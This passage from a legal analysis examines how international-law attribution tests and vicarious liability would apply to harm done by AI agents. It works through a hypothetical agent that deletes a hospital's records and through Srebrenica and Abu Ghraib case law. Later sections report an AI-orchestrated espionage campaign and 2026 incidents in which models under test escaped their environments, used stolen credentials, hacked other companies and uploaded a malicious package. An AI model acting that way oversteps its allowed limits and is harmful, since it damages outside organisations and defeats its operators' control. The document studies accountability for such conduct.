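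It would be better to treat the training as a separate act and ask who did it and whether it was wrongful. If the developer trained the model for the general market, national law governs the question. If State A's army had trained the model further on its own data before lending the unit, that training would be State A's act under Article 4, whatever powers State A later gave to the UN.

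## Who controlled the specific act

If a court treats State A's crew as a UN organ, as the Dutch Supreme Court treated Dutchbat in 2019, State A answers for the deletion only if it controlled the deletion itself. The Dutch court decided that question under Article 8 of the 2001 text. The International Law Commission wrote Article 8 mainly for private people who work for a state without being part of it, such as volunteers sent to a neighbouring country, so it can also cover a contractor or hacker who runs an AI agent on a government's behalf.

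Article 8 leaves open how much control is enough. Judges and scholars have proposed three tests. The strictest requires effective control over the specific act or operation. Overall control is looser, and a state can have it by organising and equipping a group and helping to plan its operations. The third test requires only the power to prevent the act. The choice of test matters for AI agents because the person who set the task is often separate from the company that could have switched the agent off.

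### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. A claimant needs to prove only one of these.

Suppose that State A had hired a private security firm to run the agent instead of using its own soldiers. If the defence ministry told the firm to enter the hospital's server, the firm acted on instructions. Article 5 requires the work to be governmental in nature, but that is not required here. Direction and control cover cases where nobody ordered the particular entry but the state ran the operation it belonged to. An official who sat with the firm's staff and chose which network to enter next would be directing them. The Commission discusses direction and control together, and most of the litigation has been about control.

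The state's instructions, direction or control, whichever the claimant relies on, must relate to the conduct complained of. For direction and control, the Commission requires the state to have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct to have been an integral part of it. Conduct that was only loosely connected with the operation and escaped the state's control is not attributable. A ministry that paid the firm for a year of "cyber support" would not answer for everything the firm did that year. If the ministry had ordered the mapping but not the deletion, a court would also have to apply the rules on exceeding instructions.

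Owning a company does not amount to controlling its conduct either. When Iran's state oil company seized some property, an arbitral tribunal declined to treat the seizure as Iran's act because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. But tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to a state when the state used its stake in the company to achieve a particular result. So a government does not answer for an AI developer's agents merely because it owns shares in the developer.

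### Effective control and overall control

The strict test comes from Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The International Court of Justice found that the contras were not an organ of the United States, so the United States would answer for their abuses only if Nicaragua proved that it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses took place. The contras depended heavily on American help, but they could have committed the abuses without American control. The court therefore held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for the abuses.

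In 1999 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals for war crimes, rejected the view that international law should always require a high degree of control. In the case of Duško Tadić, they had to decide whether Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces closely enough to make the war in Bosnia an international one. For forces like these, they thought it was enough that the state helped plan and supervise their operations, in addition to financing and equipping them. This test does not require anyone to trace a particular killing to an order from the capital.

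The International Law Commission treated the two rulings as addressing different questions. The Yugoslav tribunal was judging individual guilt and had to decide which rules of the law of armed conflict applied, while the International Court of Justice in the Nicaragua case was deciding whether a state was responsible. But the tribunal had framed its test as a general rule of attribution, and Bosnia later relied on it against Serbia.

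In Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and territory, so the court should consider Serbia's control over the whole campaign. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the rules of attribution are the same for every wrong unless a special rule provides otherwise, and that Bosnia had to show Serbia's instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. The court rejected the overall control test because it would stretch responsibility too far beyond the basic principle that "a State is responsible only for its own conduct". It did not attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had failed in a separate duty to prevent them.

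The court's reason is persuasive for a group with aims of its own. The Bosnian Serb leaders sometimes wanted things that Belgrade did not, and they could use Belgrade's money to pursue them. An AI agent is different because it is not a separate actor that a court could hold responsible. Refusing to attribute its act to the state therefore creates a greater risk that no one answers for the harm, though usually a contractor or some other operator still can.

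Governments also apply the strict test to cyber operations. One national position collected by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, requires proof that the state had "effective control" over a private party's operations. Chatham House (2026) concludes that such high thresholds often make it difficult to attribute cyber proxies' activities to states. The European and Chinese experts who worked with Chen and colleagues agreed on the basic rules but not on how to apply them online, where hackers conceal who they are and whom they work for.

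### The argument from the power to prevent

Tom Dannenbaum, who later criticised the Dutch ruling on the sluice, proposed a wider reading of effective control in 2010. Peacekeeping soldiers commit many abuses that neither the UN nor their own government has ordered. If control meant only giving orders, nobody would control those abuses. Dannenbaum would instead ask which body could have prevented the conduct by acting differently.

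In *Killings at Srebrenica, Effective Control, and the Power to Prevent Unlawful Conduct*, Dannenbaum (2012) applies this test equally to the state that lends troops and the organisation that borrows them. The lending state may have the power to prevent abuses because it can discipline or prosecute soldiers who disobey the UN. But it does not control an abuse that it could have stopped only by breaking the law.

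The Hague appeal court adopted this reading in 2011, citing Dannenbaum's earlier article. It held that a court should consider whether the conduct carried out a specific instruction and, if there was none, whether the UN or the state "had the power to prevent the conduct concerned". The court reasoned that Dutchbat would have obeyed if the Dutch government had told it to keep Muhamed Nuhanović in the compound.

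The government did not have to know that Dutchbat was sending Muhamed away. The court relied both on the government's unused power and on the orders Dutch officials had given about the evacuation. Without those orders, the ruling would have amounted to the very broad rule that Nollkaemper warned against.

Boutin therefore read the judgment as a ruling about causation. On her account, asking whether the Netherlands could have prevented the conduct means asking whether it caused the conduct through the control it exercised. This reading is easier to defend than the court's own wording, because it would not attribute the conduct to a state that could have intervened but played no part in the operation. But it also makes the test less useful to claimants, who rely on a state's power to prevent the conduct mainly when they cannot show that the state did anything.

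### How the Dutch courts dropped it

The Dutch appeal court abandoned the wider reading in 2017 and returned to the presumption that the UN controls troops under its command (Okada, 2019, *Effective control test at the interface between the law of international responsibility*). The court still found that the Netherlands had controlled the evacuation. The Mothers of Srebrenica then relied on the wider reading before the Supreme Court, hoping to hold the Netherlands responsible for what happened before 23:00 on 11 July.

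The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected their argument in paragraph 3.5.3 of its 2019 judgment. It held that a state does not have effective control merely because it could have prevented the act. Effective control requires "actual participation of and directions given by that State". The court had already held in paragraph 3.5.2 that a general instruction is not enough, so a claimant must show that the state was involved in the particular act.

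The reasoning in paragraph 3.5.3 is thin. The court took the phrase about participation and directions from the Commission's commentary, where the Commission used it to explain why some acts in the Nicaragua case were attributable to the United States, not to define effective control.

The ruling concerns Article 8 and may not extend to Article 7 of the 2011 text, the rule on lent organs. Okada maintains that effective control over peacekeepers differs fundamentally from the test of the same name for private persons, so a claimant relying on Article 7 could argue that the power to prevent still counts there. A Dutch court would probably not accept this, because in the ruling's next paragraph the Supreme Court described the test as factual control of the specific conduct, citing its own 2013 judgments and the Commission's commentary on Article 7. Courts elsewhere are not bound by the ruling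 and could follow the 2011 judgment instead.

### Whether the wider test would be better

The best argument for the power-to-prevent test is that the strict test favours governments that don't intervene. The Netherlands became responsible for the men in the compound because its officials had involved themselves in the evacuation. A government that had ignored its battalion would have had a better defence, even if one telephone call from a minister could have saved lives. AI agents make the problem worse because they take most of their steps without an order.

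Okada argues that the wider reading does not fairly balance the victims' need for a remedy against the UN's need to run its operations effectively. A state that answers for whatever it could have stopped has a reason to keep checking on the UN commander and to overrule orders it considers risky. Okada adds that the traditional approach can also provide remedies, as the 2017 judgment did. However, that judgment helped only the relatives of about 350 men.

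For AI, the strongest objection is that if being able to stop an agent made the developer responsible for everything the agent did, a cautious developer might hand over the model and keep no access to it. Customers would then run agents that nobody else could stop. Dannenbaum's limit to lawful means would not help much, because cutting off a customer who breaks the terms of service is usually lawful.

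It seems better to keep the strict test for attribution and deal with the failure to intervene through a separate duty to prevent harm. The developer would then answer for its own carelessness, and could breach that duty by giving up its stop button. Where no such duty exists, however, the strict test may leave the victim without a remedy.

### The 2025 judgment on Russia and the separatists

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) concerned, among other things, the shooting down of flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Armed separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk had been fighting Ukraine with Russian support, and the court attributed their conduct to Russia. However, the ruling does not change the test under Article 8.

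The court relied on Article 4, the rule on state organs. It found that Russia had devised all of the separatists' military strategy and tactics, had given them critical combat support from the start, and had kept them completely dependent on its military, political and economic help. It therefore concluded that they were de facto organs of Russia from 11 May 2014. The court reasoned that states could otherwise avoid their obligations by acting through bodies whose independence was "purely fictitious". The separatists later formally joined the Russian army and became ordinary state organs, but the court did not need to decide when.

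This is the test of complete dependence, which the contras and the Bosnian Serb army had not met. The test does not require proof of control over each operation, so the court did not need to choose between effective control, overall control and the power to prevent.

Some of the confusion about the judgment comes from the phrase "effective control". The court often writes that Russia had "effective control" over parts of Ukraine, meaning control over territory. Such control helps determine whether the people living there are within Russia's jurisdiction, and so whether Russia owes them rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, but it does not establish who fired a missile or on whose behalf.

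Commentators disagree about how well the European Court of Human Rights separated attribution from jurisdiction. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, praises the court for separating them carefully. *Redefining Jurisdiction and State Responsibility in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, an article in a student law review, argues that the court nearly merged them. It quotes a passage under which the acts of local administrations are "automatically attributable" to the state that has jurisdiction over the area. That passage does support inferring attribution from jurisdiction in occupied territory. But when the court considered the separatists' armed attacks, it explained at some length how the separatists depended on Russia. It would hardly have needed to do so if jurisdiction were enough, so Khachatryan's reading is better.

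The judgment is still useful to claimants because it shows that a group can meet the test of complete dependence. If a state set up a nominally private hacking company, paid all its bills, chose all its targets and supplied its AI agents, a claimant could cite the ruling to argue that the company was a state organ. The evidence would have to be very strong. Russia took no part in this stage of the case and gave no account of its military decisions, so the court heard no rival version of events. A government that defended itself might be able to show that the company sometimes chose its own work.

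### Applying the three tests to an agent's controls

People can control an AI agent in at least five ways. A system prompt gives the agent standing instructions before every task. A task order is an instruction for a particular occasion. Live monitoring means watching the agent work. A stop button suspends it or cuts off its access to the model. The developer's published usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the model.

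The three tests measure a state's control over people, so a court could apply them directly only to the people who ran the agent. Applying them to the agent's own controls is an analogy. It is a looser analogy still for a company, which neither set of articles binds. It nevertheless shows whom each test would bring into the hospital's case:

| Means of control | Who has it | Effective control | Overall control | Power to prevent |
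|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The integrator, unless the crew rewrote it | Only if it directs the operation in question | Some evidence, alongside help with planning | Yes, if a further instruction would have kept the agent out |
| Task order | The UN commander | Yes, for the operation ordered | Strong evidence of planning | Yes, if the commander could have narrowed or cancelled it |
| Live monitoring | State A's crew | Only if those watching also steer the agent | Evidence of supervision | Only if those watching can intervene |
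| Stop button | State A; the developer | No, if nobody used it | Not by itself | Yes, if someone could have used it in time |
| Usage policy | The developer | No, because it is a general instruction | No | Only if the developer could enforce it |

Under the effective control test, the hospital would usually have to hold responsible whoever set the task, because a task order concerns a particular operation, whereas the other four may exist for months before anyone thinks of mapping a network. The obvious candidate is the UN commander who ordered the mapping. The crew might share control if they had steered the agent from one network to the next, but they let it work alone.

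A system prompt can amount to a task order. If the integrator had written "be thorough and never leave a task unfinished", that prompt would be as general as the Dutch minister's instruction to avoid casualties. If State A's ministry had written a prompt for this one mission that named the district and told the agent to clear any server it entered, that prompt would be an instruction about the specific act that harmed the hospital.

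State A equipped the crew and prepared it for the mission, which would help the hospital show overall control. But the Tadić judges also required participation in planning and supervising operations, and the UN commander planned this one. The hospital would need evidence that State A's officers helped plan it, such as minutes of a meeting where they discussed which networks to map.

A test based on the power to prevent the harm covers many more parties. State A could have suspended the agent. The developer could have cut off access to the model. The integrator could have prevented the deletion if it could still change the network permissions remotely. The company that rented out the computers could perhaps have switched them off. The test does not rank these parties, so the hospital would still need another way to divide responsibility among them.

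A court that used the test would also have to consider how much time there was to intervene. The Hague appeal court asked what the Dutch government could have done if it had known what was happening during an evacuation that lasted two days. An AI agent may enter a server and delete its records within seconds. A developer that learned of the intrusion only from the next morning's log had the technical means to stop the agent but no realistic opportunity to use them. For the test to make sense for AI agents, a court should require both the means and the opportunity.

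### The hacking campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The company assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

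Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. In one stage the company describes, the agent worked for two to six hours, and then a human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

The human operators still directed the campaign. According to Anthropic's full report, they chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and made the final decisions about which data to take. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (The Star, 2025) quotes James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute as saying that human direction "still anchors key elements".

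Those approvals make it easy to connect the intrusions with the group. Its members set the task and repeatedly decided whether the agent should go further. The connection is no weaker because the agent did a large share of the work, just as a general remains responsible for ordering an attack that others plan in detail and carry out. If the agent had chosen the targets itself, a claimant would have had to rely on the group's decision to launch the agent.

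The harder question is whether the group's conduct was attributable to China. "State-sponsored" could describe several relationships and is not a legal category. If the operators belonged to a Chinese ministry or the army, Article 4 would apply without proof of control. If they were contractors whom an official had told to enter particular networks, they acted on instructions under Article 8. If China only paid and equipped them, the *Nicaragua* judgment suggests that this is not enough to attribute their conduct to China.

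The public evidence does not show which of these is right. The Star reports that Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the group or who the 30 targets were. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic could see what the operators did with its agent, which is good evidence about the operators, but any instructions from an official would probably have reached them through channels Anthropic could not see.

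To show effective control, a claimant would therefore need evidence that Chinese officials directed a particular intrusion, for example by choosing the target or approving the theft. To show overall control, the claimant could prove that the state equipped the group and helped plan and supervise the whole campaign. If the test were the power to prevent, it might be enough that the authorities could lawfully have stopped the group, which would be easy to argue if its members worked in China.

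The same test would also apply to Anthropic, which could ban the attackers' accounts and reports that it did so as it identified them, over the ten days after it detected the campaign. If the power to prevent an intrusion were enough for attribution, any intrusion from an account that Anthropic could have closed sooner would count as Anthropic's own espionage. That plainly misdescribes a company that was trying to stop the attackers. A victim could more sensibly complain that Anthropic acted too slowly, and would then have to show that Anthropic owed the victim a duty to act faster.

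## When the agent goes beyond its instructions

The UN commander ordered a map of a militia's network. Nobody ordered the deletion of a hospital's records, so State A and the UN can both argue that the deletion was outside the task and is attributable to neither of them. This defence fails if the crew running the agent was acting as an organ of either one, but it is more likely to succeed if the crew were private contractors.

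### Organs that disobey

Under Article 7 of the 2001 text, a state answers for what its organs and companies with public powers do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Part of the reason is practical. Spain warned in 1898 that any other rule would authorise abuse, because there was usually "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. An AI agent's logs might now provide that proof, but the state usually holds them.

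The leading example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them. Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

The rule covers only what officials do in an official capacity. The International Law Commission asks whether they acted with apparent authority, or did something so remote from their functions that it counts as private. This test is harder to apply online, because a hospital's staff see only traffic from an unfamiliar address, whereas officers who take a man to their barracks are visibly officers. A court would therefore have to ask what the crew were using the agent for. The crew member who robs a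 bank with State A's agent probably still acts privately, though Caire makes this less certain because the army gave him the means. If such robberies kept happening and State A ought to have known, it could be responsible for failing to stop them.

Article 8 of the 2011 text applies the same rule to international organisations, provided the conduct falls within the organisation's overall functions. The Commission was concerned that without this rule, victims might have no redress at all. UN lawyers take a similar approach to peacekeepers. In a 1986 memorandum, they treated a soldier as off duty if he was acting in a non-official capacity, whatever he was wearing and wherever he was. The Commission's example of clearly off-duty conduct is a member of the UN force in Lebanon who moved explosives into Israel.

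State A's crew were on duty and doing their job, so the deletion does not stop being official conduct just because they broke the order.

Suppose the crew had also told the agent to stay out of hospitals, and it went in anyway. Article 7 concerns the authority and instructions of people and public bodies, and none of them disobeyed, since the crew did as they were told. State A still does not avoid attribution. If the relevant act is running the operation, as Gaeta argues, or deciding to use the agent, as Pacholska argues, State A's own people performed it with full authority. The ignored instruction is relevant to breach, as evidence of the care the crew took.

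### Contractors who exceed their instructions

Now suppose State A had hired a private security firm to map the network. Article 7 does not cover the firm unless the law gave it public powers. Its conduct falls under Article 8 of the 2001 text, where much depends on whether State A only gave instructions or controlled the operation:

| Who ran the agent | Rule | If the conduct broke orders |
|---|---|---|
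| Army unit, or company using public powers | Article 7 (2001 text) | The state answers, if they acted in their official capacity |
| Organ or agent of the UN | Article 8 (2011 text) | The UN answers, if they acted in an official capacity and within its functions |
| Contractor on a state's instructions | Article 8 (2001 text) | The state answers only if the conduct was incidental to the mission |
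| Contractor under a state's effective control | Article 8 (2001 text) | The state answers, even if the contractor ignored particular instructions |

The third row is the difficult one for an agent that pursues a permitted goal by forbidden means. The Commission would ask whether the conduct was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". If the firm's agent had used its access to mine cryptocurrency, it would clearly have gone beyond the mission. If it broke into the hospital's server to reach the militia's network, it was serving the mission, so the break-in sounds incidental.

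But the Commission also writes, in State A's favour, that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders generally "does not assume the risk" that they will carry them out unlawfully. The word "incidental" is also inconclusive, because elsewhere in the same commentary the Commission excludes conduct that was only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and escaped the state's control. The most sensible reading is probably that the mission includes steps taken to complete the task but not steps taken for the contractor's own ends, though State A would reply that a lawful order never includes unlawful means.

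With software, a court should first check whether the firm departed from its instructions. If State A told the firm to run this agent against the militia's network and the firm did so, the people whose conduct Article 8 covers did what State A asked. On Gaeta's approach, what the agent did next is part of the operation they carried out. State A has a better defence if it told the firm to block the agent's access to every other network and the firm set the permissions carelessly, because then the firm itself broke the instruction.

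If the UN hired the same firm, it could be responsible when the firm exceeded its instructions, in circumstances where State A would not be. The Commission regards people who act on an organisation's instructions, or under its direction or control, as the organisation's agents, and Article 8 of the 2011 text applies to agents as well as organs.

### The Dutch dispute over disobeyed orders

The Mothers of Srebrenica argued that whatever Dutchbat did against UN orders was attributable to the Netherlands. In the earlier Nuhanović case, The Hague District Court (2008) had treated disobedience as relevant only if the Dutch authorities were behind it.

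In 2014 The Hague District Court dropped that condition. It held that when lent troops exceed the authority the UN gave them, or defy UN instructions on their own initiative, the state that sent them is responsible, even if it gave no order and had no influence on the particular act. The court considered the sending state to have effective control over the troops' disobedience because it selects and trains them, prepares them for the mission and can punish them.

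On 11 July, General Gobilliard ordered Dutchbat to protect the civilians in its care and withdraw its observation posts to Potočari, and forbade it to give up weapons. Dutch soldiers handed over weapons anyway, and the court attributed this to the Netherlands. It also attributed to the Netherlands the fact that soldiers stayed at the remaining observation posts, treating this as contrary to the order even though nothing suggested that anyone had passed the order on to them.

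But the court did not treat every poor decision as disobedience. Before the city fell, soldiers had left observation posts without shooting back. The court found that they had broken no order, because the UN's rules allowed but did not require them to use force.

Commentators soon objected. UCALL Blog, from Utrecht University's law school, observed that the court had made disobedience its main way of deciding who had effective control, although Article 7 of the 2011 text, on lent organs, does not deal with disobedience. Opinio Juris (2014) called the court's remarks on disobedience unconvincing. Ryngaert (2017), in *Peacekeepers Facilitating Human Rights Violations*, argued that the court had misunderstood the law of responsibility. Under Article 8 of the 2011 text, a soldier's conduct does not become the state's just because the soldier broke a UN order.

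The Hague appeal court took the same view in 2017. It held that Dutchbat was acting as a UN force when it left the observation posts and surrendered weapons, so this conduct was the UN's even if it contravened UN instructions. The Supreme Court agreed in 2019. Ryngaert and Spijkers quote its conclusion that "ultra vires conduct", meaning conduct beyond one's authority, "is in principle attributed to the international organization". The Netherlands would answer for such conduct only if it had controlled that conduct under Article 8 of the 2001 text.

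The change affected the result less than one might expect. Ryngaert points out that the 2014 court attributed many acts to the Netherlands but found it liable for only one. Most of the other complaints failed because the court had held that the Netherlands could secure human rights only for people inside the compound.

Ryngaert and Spijkers record that Tom Dannenbaum disagrees with the Supreme Court's treatment of disobeyed orders. His earlier work on the power to prevent suggests a reason, which is that the sending state is well placed to prevent disobedience. He also criticised the practical effect of the whole 2019 ruling, writing in an email quoted in FRONTLINE's *Dutch Supreme Court Will Decide if Peacekeepers Were Responsible for Srebrenica Deaths* that sending states would usually escape responsibility while immunity protected the UN, "leaving an accountability vacuum".

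Ryngaert and Spijkers use the wording of Article 8 of the 2011 text to defend the ruling. In their view, acts are attributed to the UN unless they have nothing to do with the peacekeeping mission. Even those unrelated acts are not automatically attributed to the sending state, and sometimes only the individual soldier is responsible.

They are right about the text if the troops are a UN organ, which the parties in 2019 had accepted. If a later claimant disputed this and the court found that the troops had remained organs of the sending state, Article 7 of the 2001 text would attribute their disobedient acts to that state. The state could hardly argue that the UN had effective control over soldiers who were ignoring it. The 2014 court's result is therefore defensible, though on different reasoning.

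Dannenbaum's worry about a vacuum is also fair. The Commission wanted the rule on disobedience to protect victims, and here it helped a state defeat their claim. But the vacuum comes from the UN's immunity, and under the 2014 solution victims would have to find out what the UN had ordered before they knew whom to sue. Spain described much the same difficulty in 1898.

For the hospital, the deletion would be attributable to State A under the 2014 approach, because it went beyond the UN commander's order. Under the approach of 2017 and 2019, it would be attributable to the UN, unless State A controlled the deletion itself.

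### Company tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. (The UK institute's test in July was a government-run case of the same kind.)

*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (eNCA, 2026) reports that in the first case, in mid-July, two OpenAI models left their confined test environment, which the developers had not anticipated, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system used stolen credentials to get information it needed for a task. OpenAI called the behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented".

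Anthropic then reported that three of its models had broken into three websites. Its later analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

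Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration", which it said had led a model to access the internet on its own and hack another company. Google made a similar disclosure, involving three companies according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official whom Tucker interviewed, saw no indication that any of the companies had directed its agents to enter another network. Tucker does not report what instructions OpenAI, Meta and Google wrote for their models or who configured the tests. Both facts could matter a great deal if a state had been involved.

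### The same break-ins with a different operator

If a state's intelligence agency had run these tests, the break-ins in all four cases would be the state's acts under Articles 4 and 7, because testing models would be the agency's official work. This would be true even if the state's own rules required a sealed environment or a technician had configured the network badly. The state might still argue that it had breached no obligation, and its precautions could then become relevant.

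If a contractor had run the tests on a ministry's instructions, some cases would be easier to connect with the ministry than others. Anthropic's would be the easiest, because a cybersecurity test of this kind calls for attacks. The models did the sort of thing the contractor had asked for, but they attacked real targets. OpenAI's models took information to complete their task, so a claimant could call the theft incidental to the mission. The ministry would answer that it had ordered a test in a closed environment, and that nothing outside that environment was part of the mission. For Meta and Google, a court would first need to know what task the models had.

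In each of these cases, the court would also need to know who had made it possible for the models to get out of the test environment. If the contractor had connected them to the internet against the ministry's instructions, the ministry would have a fairly strong defence that the contractor had exceeded its instructions. If the ministry's own officials had supplied the faulty environment, a claimant could rely on their conduct directly under Article 4, without proving instructions or control. If officials had directed the test run by run, the ministry would probably have had effective control, and would answer for the harm even if the contractor had ignored a particular safeguard.

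Private firms ran the tests for themselves, so the break-ins are not attributable to any state, and the firms' liability depends on national law. The most obvious American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to the company. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by eNCA, thought a prosecution was unlikely to succeed because the company would have to be at least reckless. He described recklessness as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, was more open to a case against a company that had tested its agents recklessly.

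The lack of intent may end the criminal case against a company, but under Article 7 a government agency that ran the OpenAI test could not avoid attribution by showing that nobody intended the break-in. If a human employee had broken in instead of an AI agent, the company would be liable, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out.

A civil claim looks more promising. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, told AFP that some people want companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would ask whether the company was negligent or could not have foreseen the accident. Hugging Face's chief executive said that it would not take legal action for the time being, so no court has had to choose between these approaches. Calo said that proving in a future case that the company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun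 to happen".

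## When companies answer for an agent's harm

National law governs the hospital's claims against the integrator and the developer. Its closest equivalent to attribution is vicarious liability, under which one person, usually an employer, answers for a wrong that someone else committed. Courts developed this rule for human workers, including those one firm had lent to another. It applies only partly to AI agents, because an agent is not an employee. Some newer laws can hold a company liable whether or not it controlled anyone.

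### Employers and control

English judges decide vicarious liability in two stages, as Lord Phillips explained in the UK Supreme Court's *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012). They first consider whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer is of a kind that can make the defendant liable, as employment nearly always is. They then consider whether the wrong was closely enough connected with that relationship. If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist while on his round, both tests are met, and his employer pays even if it chose and trained him well. The employer may have to pay even if the worker disobeyed instructions or committed a crime.

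In the 2012 case, 170 men alleged abuse at St William's, a residential school for boys in the north of England. Some of the teachers belonged to a Catholic order, the Brothers of the Christian Schools, but the school's managers employed them. The managers no longer disputed their own liability and argued that the order was liable too.

Lord Phillips gave five reasons why it is usually fair to make an employer pay. The employer is more likely than the worker to have money and insurance. The worker was acting on the employer's behalf, and probably as part of the employer's business. The employer created the risk by giving the worker the job. The employer also had some control over the worker, though Lord Phillips thought this meant less than it once had, because today an employer "can direct what the employee does, not how he does it". For example, a hospital's managers can decide which patients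 a surgeon operates on, but not where she makes the incisions.

The operator of an AI agent is in much the same position, since it sets the task and leaves the method to the agent. A company's excuse that nobody on its staff chose the agent's method is weaker than it sounds.

Companies do not generally answer for harm done by independent contractors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not liable for assaults by a doctor who examined job applicants for the bank, because he was in business for himself. An operator that pays another firm to run an agent for it would probably rely on that ruling. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, the same court also refused to hold a religious organisation vicariously liable for a rape, after two decades in which courts had widened this kind of liability.

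### Workers lent to another firm

In 1946 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a harbour board liable for a crane driver who negligently injured a man while hired out, with his crane, to a firm that loaded ships. The firm told him what to lift but not how to work the crane. To shift liability to the borrower, the regular employer had to show that the borrower could control how the worker did the negligent act. Lord Phillips thought this test so strict that liability would hardly ever shift.

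For about 180 years, English courts also assumed that only one employer could be liable for a worker's mistake. The Court of Appeal gave up that assumption in Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer (2005). Thermal Transfer was installing air conditioning in a factory and had subcontracted the ducting to Darwell. Darwell got its labour from a third firm, CAT, which sent a fitter, Mr Megson, and his assistant, Mr Strang. According to *Viasystems (Tyneside) Limited v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Limited*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Mr Horsley, whom Darwell had engaged, supervised them. Megson sent Strang to fetch some fittings. Strang crawled back through the new ducting instead of along the boards and set off the sprinklers, which flooded the factory.

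The trial judge had held only CAT liable. The appeal judges found that Megson and Horsley were both entitled to tell Strang how to do his work, so they held each firm liable for half. Nollkaemper had wondered when, in the peacekeeping cases, two bodies could both control one specific act. Strang's short cut is an example, because either supervisor could have told him to use the boards.

The case digest *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* quotes the two appeal judges, who gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who was entitled, "and in theory obliged", to control the negligent act so as to prevent it. He expected that two employers would seldom have equal control. Lord Justice Rix doubted that liability should depend entirely on control. He would hold both employers liable if the worker was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to do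 so.

The UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in 2012 and held the Catholic order liable alongside the school's managers. The order had sent the brothers to teach, its rules governed how they behaved, and teaching boys was its mission.

The hospital could rely on these cases if the integrator had sent an engineer with State A's crew and he had carelessly connected the agent to a live network. The integrator would argue that it had lent him to the army. On May's approach, it would still be liable if its managers were entitled to forbid the connection. On Rix's, it could be liable because the engineer was part of the integrator's business as well as the army's operation. On either approach, the integrator could not avoid liability just by showing that an army officer was giving the engineer orders.

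### The interrogators at Abu Ghraib

The Virginia contractor CACI made much the same argument in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), which the Fourth Circuit decided on appeal on 12 March. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US military ran the Abu Ghraib prison but was short of interrogators, so the government hired CACI to supply them. According to the judgment, CACI itself worried that many of the people it sent were not properly qualified. They arrived in September 2003, and between October and December, CACI staff and soldiers abused detainees. CACI's headquarters received reports of the abuse in October and did nothing to prevent more of it.

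Four former detainees sued in 2008, and the trial court later dismissed one. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the remaining three as a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist. Military police had subjected them to treatment that included sexual assault, forced nudity, dogs and prolonged stress positions. The men alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, but not that the interrogators had physically abused them.

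CACI relied on the "borrowed servant" doctrine, the American counterpart of the rule in the crane case, arguing that it had lent its interrogators to the army and so the army alone answered for them. The documents supported this argument. The government's order for interrogators put them under the "direction and control" of the military chain of command, and an organisation chart placed them in "Tiger Teams" that reported to army section leaders. An army memorandum separated operational from administrative matters, much as the UN and the Netherlands had done with Dutchbat.

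The first trial, in April 2024, ended in a mistrial because the jurors could not agree. In the second, that November, the judge told the jury to decide who directed and controlled the interrogators when the misconduct took place. The jurors asked, "Does control mean full control or some control?" The judge replied that they had to decide whether CACI had the power to control the interrogation work, and whether the army alone had that power or both did. The jury found CACI liable and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total.

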